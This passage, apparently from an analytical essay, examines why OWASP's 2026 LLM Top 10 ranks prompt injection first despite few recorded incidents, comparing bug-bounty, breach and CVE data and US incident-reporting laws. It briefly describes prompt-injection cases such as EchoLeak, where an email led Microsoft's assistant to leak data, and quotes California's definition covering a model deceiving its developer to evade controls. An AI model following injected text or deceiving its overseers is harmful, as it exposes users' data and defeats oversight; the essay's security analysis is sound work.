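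Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that improper output handling fell five places in the ranking, even though OWASP had widened the entry. A lower rank means only that OWASP now considers other risks more urgent, and the risk itself may not have shrunk.

### Where votes and incidents disagree

Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten if the risks had been ranked by incident count alone. Misinformation had the widest gap between the two measures of any risk on the list, placing near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident count.

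If misinformation came ninth in the vote and second by incidents, a weighted average of its places would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, close to its final position. The same calculation doesn't work for prompt injection, because a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would average 3.5, well behind one that came second in both. OWASP therefore probably averaged scores rather than places, and prompt injection must have won the vote by a wide margin.

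OWASP thinks good defence explains the low count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The 2026 experiments give this some support, since recent models resisted nearly all the injections in several tests. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, which fits those results less well.

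OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which covers ordinary web applications, also gives a reason for doubt. It describes injection as one of the most tested categories and the one with the most entries, known as CVEs, in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Web developers have fought injection for more than 20 years, and that attention has produced a long public record of it. It isn't obvious why attention should have the opposite effect for language models.

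Practitioners may simply overrate prompt injection. Researchers have demonstrated impressive attacks on Microsoft's and OpenAI's assistants, but the best-known attacks have no known victims, and criminals may find it easier to use a stolen password. Many people who warn about injection also sell protection against it.

The way OWASP sorted and collected incidents could also have lowered the count. EchoLeak, an attack that used an email to steal data through Microsoft's assistant, began with prompt injection and ended in disclosure, and the assistant arguably had too much access. A classifier that gave each incident a single label could have put it under any of these three headings. The choice of databases could also affect the count, because a vulnerability database lists faults in particular versions of programs, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text is hard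 to record that way. A database of harms depends largely on news reports, so it is better suited to recording misinformation, such as a lawyer's citation of invented cases, which newspapers cover.

Each explanation predicts something different.

| Why few injections appear in the count | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| Defences stop them | Many blocked attempts, and many successes against weakly defended systems |
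| Practitioners overrate the risk | Few attempts or small losses, even where defences are weak |
| Classifiers file them under their consequences | Many disclosure and agency incidents that began with injected text |
| Public databases miss them | Many cases in private records and few in public ones |

There is some evidence for the last row. HackerOne runs programmes in which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and most of those reports stay private. HackerOne (2025) counted 540% more valid reports of prompt injection than a year earlier, while the number of programmes that covered AI rose by 270%. Reports per programme therefore rose by about 73% (6.4 / 3.7 = 1.73). Researchers were evidently finding many injections that a public database might never record.

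IBM's yearly survey allows a rough comparison of strong and weak defences, though for attacks on AI in general. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Alston Privacy gives the share with incidents involving AI models or applications as 21%, and IBM found that 92% of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of organisations used such controls at all, as ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports. If all these figures describe the same sample and the same kind of control, the rates of attack are:

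- without controls: 0.21 × 0.92 ÷ 0.60 = 32%
- with controls: 0.21 × 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 4%

The difference is large, but a company that has just had a breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate. The figures are consistent with defences having a strong effect on attacks against AI, but they don't show that defences explain the low count for prompt injection in particular.

A better test would put identical agents online with and without defences and record how often people attacked each one. Providers could also publish how many injections they block and how many they later find to have succeeded. Until someone does, gaps in the public databases seem at least as likely as strong defence to explain the low number of recorded incidents. OWASP's advice to limit what a model can do if someone fools it makes sense in either case.

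OWASP counted incidents, not their costs, so its high count for misinformation does not establish the claim in Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, a review of the previous edition, rharang thought misinformation was not strictly a security issue. If an agent deletes the wrong files because of a mistaken answer, for example, the fix is a more reliable product with tighter permissions.

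### What the list leaves out

OWASP wrote the language-model list mainly for businesses that build applications on models. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing agents, explains that this list covers a model as one component of an application. A separate OWASP list, announced in December 2025, covers agents that use tools and remember earlier sessions. The web list covers ordinary web flaws. ChatGPT is a web site, an application and an agent, so its provider needs all three lists.

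Parts of the list apply directly to providers. The entry on disclosure, for instance, includes leaks through timing, the length of answers and shared caches. But the list has no entry for fake accounts or for customers who use a model to write scams. Copying a model through its answers appears in the list as a form of unbounded consumption, which is little help to a provider worried about someone breaking in and stealing the weights. The missing password on DeepSeek's database was an ordinary web security failure, so it belongs on the other list.

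Some recorded "incidents" are not attacks. A CVE entry shows that someone found a flaw, often one that nobody has used in an attack. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public collection maintained by emmanuelgjr, also counts laboratory demonstrations and has an entry for each type of attack that a particular testing tool can try. There is no evidence that OWASP used this collection, but two totals of "AI incidents" are comparable only if both count the same kind of event.

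For a provider, the largest gap in CVE records is hosted services. CVE entries mainly tell people which software to update. When OpenAI fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the company has little reason to request an entry. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would issue CVE entries for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to do, and EchoLeak received one. If other providers don't do the same, a database will make free software look more dangerous than a closed service with the same faults.

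A vote among people who work on AI security is also likely to favour the problems they work on. OWASP (2026) lists sponsors that sell AI security products, and Wilson works for one such company, Exabeam. Most of the advice would probably still benefit the sponsors' customers.

### Ordinary web flaws and breaches

OWASP's web list uses better data. Contributors tested more than 2.8 million applications and reported how many had each type of flaw. On average, 3.73% of the applications had a given flaw in the top category, broken access control, where a site lets users see or do things they should not. The count for language models doesn't include the total number of applications, so it can't be turned into a rate. If the number of applications built on models doubles and the number of incidents rises by half, the average application has become safer even though total incidents have increased.

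Misconfiguration ranks second on OWASP's web list, and software supply-chain failures rank third. Injection fell from third to fifth. OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from its data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. Supply-chain failures were a top concern in the survey but appeared little in the data, which OWASP attributes to the difficulty of testing for them. As with prompt injection, OWASP explained a low count in a way that supports the voters. Both explanations are plausible, but if OWASP can always explain away low counts, its data can never show that the voters are wrong.

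Much of what has gone wrong at providers falls under the first three categories on the web list. Meta's chatbot showed people other users' prompts because of broken access control, DeepSeek misconfigured its database, and OpenAI lost data through Mixpanel.

General breach statistics look similar. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. This was the first time in 19 years that stolen credentials were not the most common starting point; they accounted for 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, a share 60% higher than the year before. The data run from November 2024 to October 2025, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes, so they don't capture the effects of the strongest recent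 models. Hacktron's route into OpenAI, through an unpatched image library on a supplier's server, would fit both the software-flaw and third-party categories.

SecurityBrief reports that HackerOne's customers paid more than $2.1 million in bug bounties for AI flaws in the year covered by HackerOne's 2025 report. That was about 2.6% of the $81 million they paid in total. The share depends partly on which products companies let outsiders test and how much they offer for each type of flaw.

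HackerOne (2026) reports that valid reports of AI flaws rose 222% in two years. The previous year's edition reported a rise of 210% in one year. If both editions counted the same way, reports more than tripled in the first year and then grew by only about 4% in the second. Reports of improper output handling, which OWASP had just moved to the bottom of its list, rose 264% over the two years. HackerOne also found that the number of valid reports still awaiting a fix had grown by 131%, although companies were fixing flaws faster. Many of those unfixed flaws are probably missing from public databases.

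*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. That is between 4% and 5% of the roughly 48,000 CVEs published that year.

In IBM's survey, the share of breached organisations reporting an attack on AI models or applications rose from 13% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Another 8% in 2025 didn't know whether they had suffered one (IBM, 2025). The rise may reflect wider use of AI and better detection as well as more attacks. Prompt injection cost its victims an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. This 18% difference is too small to justify ranking a rare attack first, and the average may depend on very few cases.

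The samples and the publishers' interests vary a good deal.

| Publisher | Sample | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language-model list | 6,639 sorted incidents and the votes of practitioners | Sponsors sell AI security products |
| OWASP, web list | More than 2.8 million tested applications and a survey | Security companies supplied much of the data |
| Verizon | A year of breaches reported by many contributors | Sells security services |
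| HackerOne | 92,194 valid reports, and surveys of 111 security leaders and 408 researchers | Sells bug-bounty programmes |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2,130 CVEs | Their employer sells security software |
| IBM | 602 breached organisations in 16 countries | Sells security products |

None of these counts separates out the companies that run public language-model services. IBM's 21% is also a share of organisations that had already suffered a breach, so it doesn't measure how common attacks on AI are among all companies.

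### What the new reporting laws will add

American states have begun to require some disclosure from providers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report such an incident. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

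California's definition covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, such as a model's help with a weapon that kills more than 50 people;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

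New York's definition is broadly similar. Almost none of the publicly known incidents at providers would qualify. The ChatGPT cache bug, DeepSeek's open database and Hacktron's takeover of OpenAI accounts all fall outside the four categories. Under California's definition, even a theft of weights counts only if somebody is hurt as a result.

Ordinary breach-notification laws apply only when an intruder takes certain kinds of data. In California, these include a person's name with details such as a Social Security number or medical information, or a login with its password. The company must tell the people affected within 30 days, and the attorney general publishes notices of larger breaches. Reports under SB 53 go to the state and stay confidential, although the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027.

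Some serious losses fall under neither kind of law. For example, if a thief copied a million conversations about failing marriages, the provider might not have to tell anyone unless the conversations contained one of the listed types of data. Audits could reveal more, because auditors can ask about incidents that a company never had to report, but the public will benefit only if auditors can publish what they find.

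The most useful figure for the dispute over prompt injection would be the number of successful injections a provider finds per million outside pages and emails its agents read, but none of the three laws requires providers to report it.
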